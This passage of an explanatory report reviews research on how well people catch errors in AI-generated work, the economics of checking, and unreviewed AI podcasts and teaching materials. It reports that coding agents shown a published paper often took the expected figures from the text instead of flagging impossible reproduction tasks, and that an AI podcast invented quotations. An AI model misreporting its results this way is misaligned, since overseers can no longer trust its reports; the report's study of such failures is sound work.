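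The programmers' results also cast doubt on the model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer, because most of the programmers made some effort to check and still missed the defect. If extra effort achieves little, it matters less that reviewers try less hard when the AI is better.

### Knowledge, familiarity and suspicion

People who knew the subject better found more of the errors that required such knowledge. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Only six people were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact rates are uncertain. The benefit of subject knowledge is consistent with the 31% catch rate for the emissions rules, which few of the online workers are likely to have known beforehand.

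Expertise gave less protection when the error was already visible. Teachers' years of experience made no clear difference to the AI label's effect on them. The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology, and little or none on their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues urge caution in comparing these groups because some of their ranges of uncertainty overlap. Still, the results don't suggest that people comfortable with technology supervise it better.

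Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the differences in Dell'Acqua's experiment. They did better with the weaker AI, but worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was very good. Dell'Acqua argues that they were more willing to rely on their own judgement. This helps an expert who knows more than the AI about the case and hurts one who knows less.

Reviewers' performance also varied with their attitudes to AI. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about these attitudes a week before the task, telling them it was for an unrelated study. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than demographic traits did. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were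 less likely to.

Part of the sceptics' advantage may come from the design of the emissions task. Sceptics also flagged more correct figures, but this did little to lower their accuracy because four figures in seven were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 40% of correct figures, while a more trusting reviewer catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. On the seven scored tables, the sceptic would be right 71% of the time and the other reviewer 69%. In a report where one figure in a hundred is wrong, the sceptic would be right only 60% of the time and the other reviewer 80%. The sceptic would still catch more of the errors, but would wrongly flag about 40 of every 100 figures.

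### Confidence and time

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether their code was correct. The silent defect survived in 43 programming tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Average confidence also hardly changed after participants saw how their first three programs had done (4.17 before, 4.09 after).

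In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who could use a chatbot were more confident than those working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants were equally confident whether the chatbot was set to give right or wrong answers. Still, each extra ten points of confidence on the 100-point scale went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer. The programming study may have been too small to detect a relationship of that size.

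People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Sixteen programmers each fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave these ratings at the end of each task, so finding the defect could have made them feel more thorough.

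The time participants spent is hard to interpret for a similar reason. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped, but repairing the code also takes time. In the emissions study, where people only had to flag a figure or type in a new one, they averaged about 55 seconds whether their answer was right or wrong. This suggests repairs account for at least some of the five-minute difference.

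Programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%, against 43%), possibly because they were reading the code. Eye-tracking and heart-rate data did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

### How long a warning lasts

When programmers had just seen the agent's code fail visibly, they fixed the silent defect in the next task 50% of the time (12 of 24). With one correct task in between, they fixed it only 9.1% of the time (1 of 11). Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that a failure briefly makes people more careful.

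Even that may be too strong, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. The two groups add up to 13 fixed defects, but the overall rate reported for tasks after a visible failure implies 14. One more fix in the smaller group would double its rate to 18%. It is also hard to explain the low rate by saying the warning wore off. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so people who had forgotten the warning should have returned to about that rate. Differences between the people or tasks in the two groups may explain much of the gap.

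Learning about their own mistakes seemed to help people for longer. After three tasks, the programmers saw whether each of their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. One participant began to suspect a trap after expecting to pass all three tasks and failing one. Practice with the tool could also account for some of the improvement.

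People may not become more careful after an AI's early errors if they have to notice those errors for themselves. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. Nobody told participants how they had done, so anyone who accepted the three wrong figures had no reason to become suspicious.

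A general warning makes people expect errors without showing them what one looks like. In an experiment on classification, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of people who received such a warning later reported having noticed mistakes, compared with 81.6% of those who received no warning. These figures measure whether people remembered noticing any mistakes and don't show how many they caught.

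### From short tasks to long reports

The table shows what people reviewed in each study and how often the AI was wrong. The results are not directly comparable because each study defined success differently.

| Study | Participants | What they reviewed at one time | How often the AI was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | One short program | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silently | Fixed 39% of silent defects |
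| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | One figure beside its source | 4 of the 7 scored tables | Caught 31% to 82% of errors, depending on the type |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | One mark beside a list of right and wrong answers | Always | Removed about half of the error in harsh marks and less in lenient ones |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people in three experiments and a small online sample | One puzzle | About half the time | Rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 20% of the cases where they consulted a wrong chatbot |
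| Dell'Acqua | 181 recruiters | One CV | About 1%, 15% or 25% of the time | Chose correctly about 75% of the time with the two weaker AIs |

In four of the five studies, the AI was wrong far more often than a current system would be in a typical report, so people reviewing a real report could miss a larger share of its errors because of the prevalence effect. They would also have to find the claims worth checking. Beck and colleagues showed participants one figure with its source directly below and asked whether the figure was correct.

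Other differences could make real reviewers better than these participants. Real reviewers often know the subject, can take as long as they like and may have to answer for the result. One programmer said the tasks didn't feel important enough to deserve much effort and that they would check more when the stakes were high. But the small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered to the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, perhaps because few expected to win it or because participants were already doing their best.

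The experiments also planted only a limited range of errors. Apart from the programs, every faulty item showed participants a wrong answer that they could compare with a table, a list or their own reasoning. None of these items tested whether participants would notice an omission, such as a paper missing from a podcast meant to cover six.

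## When a human check improves the work and when it is worth its cost

Reviewers miss many errors, but an imperfect review can still be worth doing, depending on how accurate the work already is, whether the reviewer introduces new mistakes, how long the checking takes and how much harm an uncaught error would do. Researchers have compared different levels of human involvement in several kinds of task, and we can use simple arithmetic to weigh any improvement against the time and money spent on review.

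### More and less human involvement

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested three levels of human involvement in a demanding check of published research. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article with the original data and code, and to look for errors in the code. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, the code or the data themselves. The teams worked in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

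Human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams that succeeded took about three hours on average, roughly twice as long as the others.

When teams searched for coding errors, human-only teams found an average of 1.70 major ones, meaning errors that could affect the article's claims. AI-assisted teams found 0.74 and AI-led teams 0.23. So ChatGPT made no clear difference when people could see whether their result matched the article, but it seems to have made them worse at finding errors when nothing alerted them. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may have tried harder when they had no AI to share the responsibility. Even so, teams missed about 85% of the known errors on average across the three groups, so human review was a weak safeguard with or without AI.

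AI agents can now do much of the reproducing alone. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers and let them work without human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the individual results right, and got every result right in 78.0% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Both models have since been superseded. The two studies used different papers, but researchers had already reproduced nearly all the results in both, so the 37% from 2024 is a poor guide to what an unsupervised agent can do today. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether agents find errors in the code, where people without AI had their clearest advantage.

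Letting an agent make the first attempt at reproducing a study could save a lot of money. Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate that reproducing one economics study costs $365. If an agent handled 78% of papers and people did the rest, the average human cost would fall to about $80 per paper. This works only if someone can tell which attempts failed. An agent that can see the published figure may copy it, so a matching figure doesn't prove that the attempt succeeded.

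Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's recognition rate fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected numbers from the text. When the researchers added an instruction to favour results close to the published ones, Codex's rate fell further, to 60.0%, while Claude Code's was 70.0%. These rates are rough because there were only ten such tasks, but they suggest that an agent's apparent success is better evidence when the agent has not seen the answer.

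Finding facts in long documents is closer to the work behind a study guide or a report. In *Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction and data annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025), three financial analysts answered questions about large banks from the banks' public documents. They answered some questions by hand. For others, they first used an AI tool "naively", sending one prompt and accepting the first answer. They later returned to those questions and used the tool interactively, so they could ask follow-up questions or open the documents if they doubted the answer.

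| How the analysts worked | Agreement with a research team's vetted answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 52.9% | 4.0 |
| Naive use of the tool | 58.9% | 0.3 |
| Interactive use of the tool | 65.9% | 1.2 |

In the interactive round, the analysts opened the documents for only 24% of the easy questions and just under 40% of the harder ones. This selective checking was associated with a gain of seven percentage points over naive use and added less than a minute per question. Some of the gain may come from seeing the questions a second time, though at least two weeks had passed.

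The averages also combine opposite results. The analyst with the most AI experience rose from 33.3% by hand to 75.0% with interactive use, while the analyst who knew the subject best fell from 72.9% to 66.7%. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and the tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Still, an expert who starts from an AI's answer may do worse than if they had started from the documents.

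A larger trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), compared two ways of collecting data for systematic reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. In one, people extracted the data. In the other, versions of Claude from 2024 or earlier extracted it and a person verified it. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%. Major errors were about equally common (2.5% and 2.7%), and AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

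A person who checks an AI's draft can therefore match people who do all the work, and finish sooner. But the trial had no group that used the AI's data unchecked, so it doesn't show how much the checking added. Missing items were the most common error under both methods.

### How a reviewer can make good work worse

Human involvement can also lower the quality of an AI's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

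When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, adding people to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

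These experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and most tested classifiers, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) and found a similar pattern in almost entirely different studies. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 results). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). That gap shrank to −0.20 without the outlying experiments, and results varied widely between experiments.

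*AutoAnalysis* is itself an AI-generated report, made with little human involvement. AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent from another company found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in a further 30 papers. A sample of 30 could still miss rare errors, but a few scattered ones would barely change an average of 1,955 results. A single error matters more in a study guide, because a student may rely on any one sentence.

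*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a person checking an AI's work would be at least as accurate as the AI if they weighed all the evidence correctly, and more accurate if they also knew anything that the AI's evidence didn't include. A check can reduce accuracy when the person weighs the evidence badly, for example by trusting the AI too little or by counting evidence twice when both have relied on it.

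The kind of check therefore matters. Someone judging a hotel review has the same text as the AI and can only second-guess the AI's judgment, while a biology teacher who opens the textbook brings evidence that the guide may not reflect. In more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so its results are better evidence about second-guessing than about looking things up. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

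People can add a lot when they have several answers to choose from. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone got just over a third right, and an AI picked at random got just over half. Choosing the best AI for every question would have scored only about 75%. The teams' final answer differed from both AIs' answers just 7.7% of the time, so people helped mainly by choosing well between the two. A teacher who asks one system for one guide has no second answer to compare it with.

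### What a partial check leaves behind

Suppose a study guide makes *n* claims, each with probability *p* of being wrong. The teacher checks a share *s* of them, picked at random, and finds and fixes a share *d* of the errors among those. On average, the number of residual errors is

*n* · *p* · (1 − *s* · *d*).

The table applies this to a guide with 60 claims and a teacher who catches 70% of the errors in the claims they check. The last column shows how serious an error must be to justify spending one minute checking one claim. The next part explains this column.

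| Error rate per claim | Errors before review | After checking a fifth of the claims | After checking every claim | Loss that justifies a one-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 48 minutes |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 143 minutes |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 286 minutes |

Checking a fifth of the claims removes only 14% of the errors (0.2 × 0.7), whatever the error rate. A better model can prevent far more. If the error rate falls from 3% to 0.5%, an unchecked guide has 0.3 errors on average, compared with 0.54 in the older model's guide after the teacher has checked every claim. A school with an hour to spare may therefore reduce errors more by switching to a better model than by checking the guide.

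The 70% figure is also optimistic. The programmers who supervised a coding agent fixed only 39% of silent defects. At that rate, checking a fifth of the older model's guide would leave 1.66 errors. The detection rate may fall further as errors become rarer, because of the prevalence effect.

The formula assumes that the teacher never makes a correct claim wrong. If the teacher does this to a share *f* of the correct claims they check, the review adds *n* · (1 − *p*) · *s* · *f* errors. If *f* is 1 in 100, checking a fifth of the older model's guide still reduces the errors from 1.8 to 1.66, but checking a fifth of the newer model's guide increases them from 0.3 to 0.38. The teacher is equally careful with both guides, but the newer model's guide has far fewer errors to fix and about as many correct claims that the teacher could make wrong.

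Review reduces errors only if *f* is less than *p* · *d* / (1 − *p*), which is about 2.2% at the higher error rate and 0.35% at the lower one. Above that limit, review adds errors, which is one way people could make a strong AI's work worse, as they did in the hotel review task. A teacher who changes a claim only after finding the correct version in the textbook should stay well under either limit, but one who edits from memory might not.

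### When one more check pays

Checking a claim has a cost *c*, such as a minute of the teacher's time. The check does some good only if the claim is wrong, which has probability *p*, and the teacher notices, which has probability *d*. It then prevents a loss *L*, the harm the error would have done minus the effort of fixing it. The average benefit is therefore *p* · *d* · *L*, and the check is worth making when

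*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *p* · *d* gives the smallest loss that justifies the check. For a one-minute check that catches 70% of errors, that loss is 1/(0.03 × 0.7), or about 48 minutes, when 3% of claims are wrong. When 0.5% are wrong, it is 1/(0.005 × 0.7), or about 286 minutes. An error that wastes an hour of someone's time therefore justifies the check in the first case but not in the second.

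People who check less as models improve may therefore be acting reasonably. Reading the newer model's guide line by line would take an hour and prevent 0.21 errors on average, so the teacher would spend almost five hours per error prevented. If a typical error causes ten minutes of confusion in class, planning a lesson would be a better use of the time.

The case for less review is stronger when the alternative is ordinary human work. Gartlehner and colleagues found that trained people working without AI got 11% of the data items wrong. The right comparison when deciding whether to release an unread guide is with what the teacher would otherwise have written, which would also have had errors.

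The bank study's figures allow a rough estimate from real work. Interactive use took 0.9 minutes more per question than naive use and produced seven more acceptable answers per 100 questions. Each additional acceptable answer therefore took about 13 minutes, a short time because errors were so common. With that tool, the extra effort was worthwhile for any question where a wrong answer would do more harm than losing 13 minutes, which probably includes most figures in a report on a bank.

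The rule applies to each claim separately, because the claims in a guide differ in how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. A wrong birth date for a scientist does little harm, while a wrong entry in the answer key may lower students' marks. A teacher can reasonably skip the biography and look up every answer in the key.

However, users rarely know the numbers they need to apply the rule. As with the unchecked rent reports, *p* is hard to estimate, and the loss is even harder to judge from experience. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 do no harm and the other one causes a loss of 1,000 hours. The average loss is then an hour per error, which justifies a one-minute check at an error rate of 3%. Yet nearly everyone who skips the check will see no harm and may conclude that the check was unnecessary.

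The total number of errors can also rise even when each guide contains fewer. A teacher who made one guide a week with the older model and checked a fifth of it passed on about 1.55 errors a week. If the newer model is so convenient that the teacher makes six guides a week and reads none of them, that rises to 1.8. Students may still be better off with six guides, each far more reliable than the old one.

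### When to check during a long task

A user can also check an agent's work before it is finished. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled how often users should do this. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. The participants usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

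The model calculates which checkpoints minimise the user's total expected time, working backwards from the end of the task. For each possible next checkpoint, it starts with the time needed to confirm that the work so far is correct. For every step where the first mistake might have occurred, it then adds the probability of that mistake multiplied by the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the steps since. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. For a user who has confirmed the first step, the schedule with the lowest expected time is to check again after the second and third steps, then let the agent finish.

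In a simplified example, an agent does a ten-step task and gets each step right 90% of the time. After a check, it redoes every step from its first mistake onward, at 20 seconds per step. The example assumes that finding the mistake takes no time and that the redone steps are correct. With a single check at the end, the agent redoes 4.1 steps on average. An extra check after the fifth step reduces this to 2.6 steps and saves about 30 seconds, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the extra check saves only about five seconds. More reliable agents therefore need fewer interruptions, just as better models need fewer checks of the finished product.

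Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%, and 39 participants preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

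The average saving is probably overstated. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, but agents with the accuracy assumed in the simulation would have completed about a third of their tasks without one, and extra checks on those tasks would only add time. Zhou and colleagues also assumed that correct and incorrect work are clearly different, so a user who checks can tell which it is. But in their small first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that was arguably a poor choice but not plainly wrong.

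The model fits some errors in a study guide or report better than others. If the agent misunderstands the audience or chooses poor sources, everything it writes afterwards may need redoing, so checking the outline and source list first can prevent the need to rewrite a whole draft. But the teacher can correct a misplaced fact, such as the one about glycolysis, as easily in the finished guide as halfway through, so interrupting the agent early would save little work.

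### When someone else bears the loss

The checking rule gives the wrong answer when the person who decides whether to check bears only part of the loss. Suppose an error in a study guide takes the teacher ten minutes to explain and confuses each of 30 students for five minutes. At an error rate of 3%, a one-minute check is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 48 minutes. The combined loss is 160 minutes, so the check is worthwhile for the class as a whole, but a teacher who counts only their own ten minutes will skip it.

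At an error rate of 0.5%, the combined loss no longer reaches the threshold of 286 minutes. But if a hundred students use the guide, the loss comes to 510 minutes, and the check is worthwhile again. The loss grows with the number of readers, while the check still takes one minute. Someone who publishes a guide or a podcast for thousands of people therefore has a much stronger reason to check it than someone who makes one for personal use, though both may be equally tempted to skip the check.

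In offices, a colleague often bears the loss. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look finished but have little substance. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and each case had taken them almost two hours to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers.

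Those two costs are consistent only if the $186 a month applies just to the 40% of workers who received workslop, which averages to about $75 a month across all workers. If it applied to all 10,000 workers, the total would be $22 million a year.

Much of the reported time may not be extra. BetterUp reports that dealing with each case took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work. If so, the net waste would be closer to 20 minutes a case than to two hours. The rest is either time the sender saved and the recipient lost, or time the recipient would have needed even for a good report.

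Other objections concern what the survey left out. Collins, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, argues that a cost estimate has to account for what people would have received without AI. Colleagues sent each other bad reports before chatbots, and those who now send bad AI-generated ones might have written something as bad or worse. The survey also covered only poor work that recipients noticed, so it omitted any time that good AI-assisted work saved them. It is therefore not evidence that AI reduces productivity overall. Another reason for caution is that BetterUp sells coaching, so it gains if employers see workslop as a problem with their staff.

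The survey is still a useful example of work being shifted from one person to another. In the follow-up article *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) describe such work as moving mental effort from the sender to the recipient, and they blame management rather than the technology. This fits the checking rule, because an employee under pressure to produce more has to spend all the time a check takes but bears little of the loss from skipping it. Their employer pays for both people's time and would often want more checking than the employee chooses to do.

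Leaving the check to the recipient sometimes makes sense. If the charity's researcher would need half an hour to verify a figure on rents, and the housing economist who receives the report can tell at a glance whether it is right, the economist should check it. But the researcher needs to tell the economist that nobody has checked it yet.

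## Podcasts, guides and reports issued with little review

When someone publishes AI-generated work without checking it, readers and listeners are left to find the errors. Public cases can show how an error got past any existing checks, who noticed it and what the publisher did next, but not how often unreviewed work goes wrong, because only the failures make news. Suppose organisations publish 10,000 reports without reading them, 1% have serious errors and outsiders expose one in 20 of the faulty ones. The public would hear of five faulty reports, the same number as if 10% had serious errors and outsiders exposed one in 200.

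Many AI-generated products probably go out unread. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees review all of its content before use. A similar share said employees check 20% or less.

### Podcasts that nobody hears first

In 2025, the startup Inception Point AI had eight employees and released about 3,000 podcast episodes a week, at a cost of about $1 each. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, AI models scan the internet and suggest topics. An employee picks a topic and one of more than 120 artificial hosts, and the system generates the episode in about an hour. The subjects range from local pollen counts to a biography of Anna Wintour.

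The company reviews episodes more closely when it sees more risk in the topic. It mostly chooses subjects that it expects AI to handle well, and releases those episodes without a person hearing them. Several language models cross-check the content for invented facts. For "hard politics or hard news", someone listens before release, as employees did with episodes on the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

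Rough figures suggest that paying someone to listen to each episode once would turn the company's average profit into a loss. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, sampled 19 episodes totaling 202 minutes, or just under 11 minutes each. Listening to 3,000 episodes of that length would take 13 full-time employees about a week. TheWrap reports that an episode makes a profit with 20 listeners, which implies income of about five cents per listener. If the person checking earned $20 an hour, listening to an episode would cost about $3.50 and raise the break-even point to around 90 listeners. The network had 12 million downloads from roughly 150,000 episodes, or about 80 each.

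Indicator's reporter listened to 19 episodes and heard startling groans, randomly repeated words and incomprehensible sentences. When the audio worked, the episodes were mostly basic facts padded with metaphors. This is one person's reaction to a small sample, and it concerns sound and depth more than accuracy.

Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* describes clearer evidence that nobody had listened. In spring 2026, an episode of the company's Spanish-language series on the writer Julio Cortázar included an English passage in which an AI tool repeatedly asked for clarification. The previous episode ended with the tool declining to help, also in English. Anyone who played either episode to the end would have noticed, even without knowing anything about Cortázar. If the automated cross-checks ran on these episodes, they missed these errors too.

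The same week, the company released 20 wellness shows in under 75 minutes, on subjects such as vaccinations, panic attacks and gambling addiction. Jeanine Wright, its chief executive, had told Podnews in 2025 that somebody listens to health content before release. The company could have reviewed the shows earlier and released them together, so the speed doesn't prove that nobody listened. But reviewing by risk protects listeners only if the company keeps doing it as output grows, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

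Wright's main defence is that cheap production serves small audiences that no one could previously afford to make shows for. This argument is reasonable for a local pollen report, where the alternative is probably no podcast and an error does little harm, but weaker for vaccination advice, which listeners can easily get elsewhere. Wright has also dismissed people who call all AI-generated content "slop" as "probably lazy luddites". According to a summary on the hosting site Podbean, however, Wright accepts that the early episodes were poor and says they have improved.

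Disclosure has been inconsistent, although TheWrap was told that every AI host says what it is at the start of an episode. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* found no disclosure in a knitting show in September 2025, and the Cortázar episodes had none in their audio.

By mid-2026, Inception Point AI had more than 10,000 active shows, according to Quartz. The Podcast Index, an open directory, estimated that about 39% of all new podcast feeds in one nine-day period were probably AI-generated. It uses AI to identify these feeds. Apple now requires podcasters to disclose when AI produces a material part of a show. The hosting service RSS.com keeps AI-heavy shows out of its advertising marketplace unless they reach a minimum audience and pass a human review.

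A rival network, Daily News Now, released episodes that closely followed other outlets' articles. In early 2026, Indicator counted at least 433 of the network's shows, which together released roughly 11,000 episodes a day. One episode appeared 17 minutes after Duke University's student newspaper published a profile of a pole vaulter, and it repeated almost all of the article's facts, often in the same order and sometimes in the same words. Bill Adair, a journalism professor at Duke, came across the show while searching for a podcast by the athlete, who was one of his students. Indicator then examined more than 100 episodes from seven shows and found that they often followed other outlets' articles in the same way.

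The network's creator, Corey Cambridge, said these examples were errors and a tiny fraction of its output. An automated accuracy check would be unlikely to catch them, because an episode that closely copies a correct article is faithful to its source.

### Launching after a failed test

The Washington Post launched Your Personal Podcast in its app in December 2025 even though people at the newspaper had found errors in it before release. The product makes episodes from Post articles based on each user's reading history. One language model writes the scripts and a second checks them for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). Because episodes differ between users, editors can test samples but can't hear every episode.

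Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported that between 68% and 84% of sample scripts failed in three rounds of internal testing. Testers from the newsroom classed each script as publishable or not and were told to fail any they were unsure about, so the figures are not rates of factual error. But even if half of the failures reflected excessive caution, at least a third of the scripts would have been unfit to publish.

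The internal review concluded that further small prompt changes were unlikely to improve the results much without adding risk. The product team still recommended releasing the podcast. It planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and to label the podcast as unfinished and prone to error.

Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports that Post staff found mispronunciations, misattributed quotations and invented quotations less than 48 hours after the podcast's launch. The podcast also sometimes inserted commentary, for example by presenting a source's words as the newspaper's own position. A note in the app advised listeners to verify the information against the original articles. This leaves the checking to people who may have chosen audio because they were driving or cooking.

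The Post justified going ahead as a software company would. A spokesperson said digital products go through design, prototyping and a beta stage, and launch fully only if they succeed with customers. Bailey Kattleman, the head of product, wanted something flexible enough for younger listeners on the move. A product executive at a rival news organisation told Tani that personalisation is among the features users request most often.

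The newsroom's union objected that the Post corrects errors in its articles, and asked why it would support a technology held to a lower standard. Calling a product a beta excuses faults that mainly inconvenience people who agreed to try it, but an invented quotation also harms the person misquoted, who did not agree to the trial.

The Post kept the podcast running, according to Quartz. In May, MIT (2026) published an interview with Vineet Khosla, the newspaper's chief technology officer, and its summary still describes the personalised podcasts as an experiment. Neither source gives a newer failure rate, but the Post has a way to produce one. Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* reports that the product team built a system to score factual accuracy, attribution, tone of voice and how engaging an episode is.

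### Teaching materials

Researchers have graded whole sets of AI-generated teaching materials, including the good examples, and many of the results are favourable. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), a language model described misconceptions that might explain students' wrong answers in immunology and physiology. Expert faculty rated 93.8% of the descriptions "excellent", the top of three grades. They found no invented facts, though one noted a small imprecision in the model's reasoning. The test was fairly forgiving, because a description only had to give a plausible misconception, not cover everything a student might get wrong.

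*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent learning gains in preparation for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Experts also compared lesson plans and practice problems from different AI systems on criteria such as relevance, use of time and the accuracy of answer keys. Those comparisons only rank the systems, so they don't show how many errors even the best one makes.

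Another favourable result is weaker than it sounds. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) compares students whose lessons were planned entirely by ChatGPT with students whose lessons were planned by teachers. Their scores on a 25-question test did not differ significantly (*t* = 0.851, *p* = 0.400), and the paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective. But the *t* and *p* values imply that only about 40 students took part. A trial of that size would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three, so it can't rule out that the AI plans were less effective.

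When experts criticise AI teaching materials, they often say the materials lack depth. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) is a study of an AI lesson planner for schools with few resources that writes plans in English and in Kannada, an Indian language. The curators who reviewed the plans considered the English ones high-quality and suitable for the classroom, but the stated learning outcomes were often superficial and missed much of the topic, so they needed extensive editing. One curator thought that writing the outcomes required an expert teacher, but that reviewing the rest of the plan might not.

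*GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) summarises a study of music teaching that found a similar weakness. Teachers had trouble telling AI-written lesson plans from human ones, yet rated the human plans higher for quality. They looked for specific detail and signs of familiarity with a classroom.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators* tested podcasts about theories of education that NotebookLM made for doctors who teach. The doctors agreed strongly that the episodes were well produced and useful, but specialists in medical education, who were better placed to notice omissions, warned that the episodes might be oversimplified. The evaluators also gave consistently low scores for the transparency of the editorial process.

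Factual errors still occur, and they don't affect all students equally. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on statistics exams and found errors in 7%. The error rate was 2.6% when the student's answer was correct and 11.1% when it was wrong. The students who most needed the feedback were therefore about four times as likely to get a faulty explanation, and probably less able to recognise it.

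The errors also clustered. Feedback on 13 of the 38 exam tasks contained no errors, while one mistake about the scale of a variable accounted for 30 faulty pieces of feedback.

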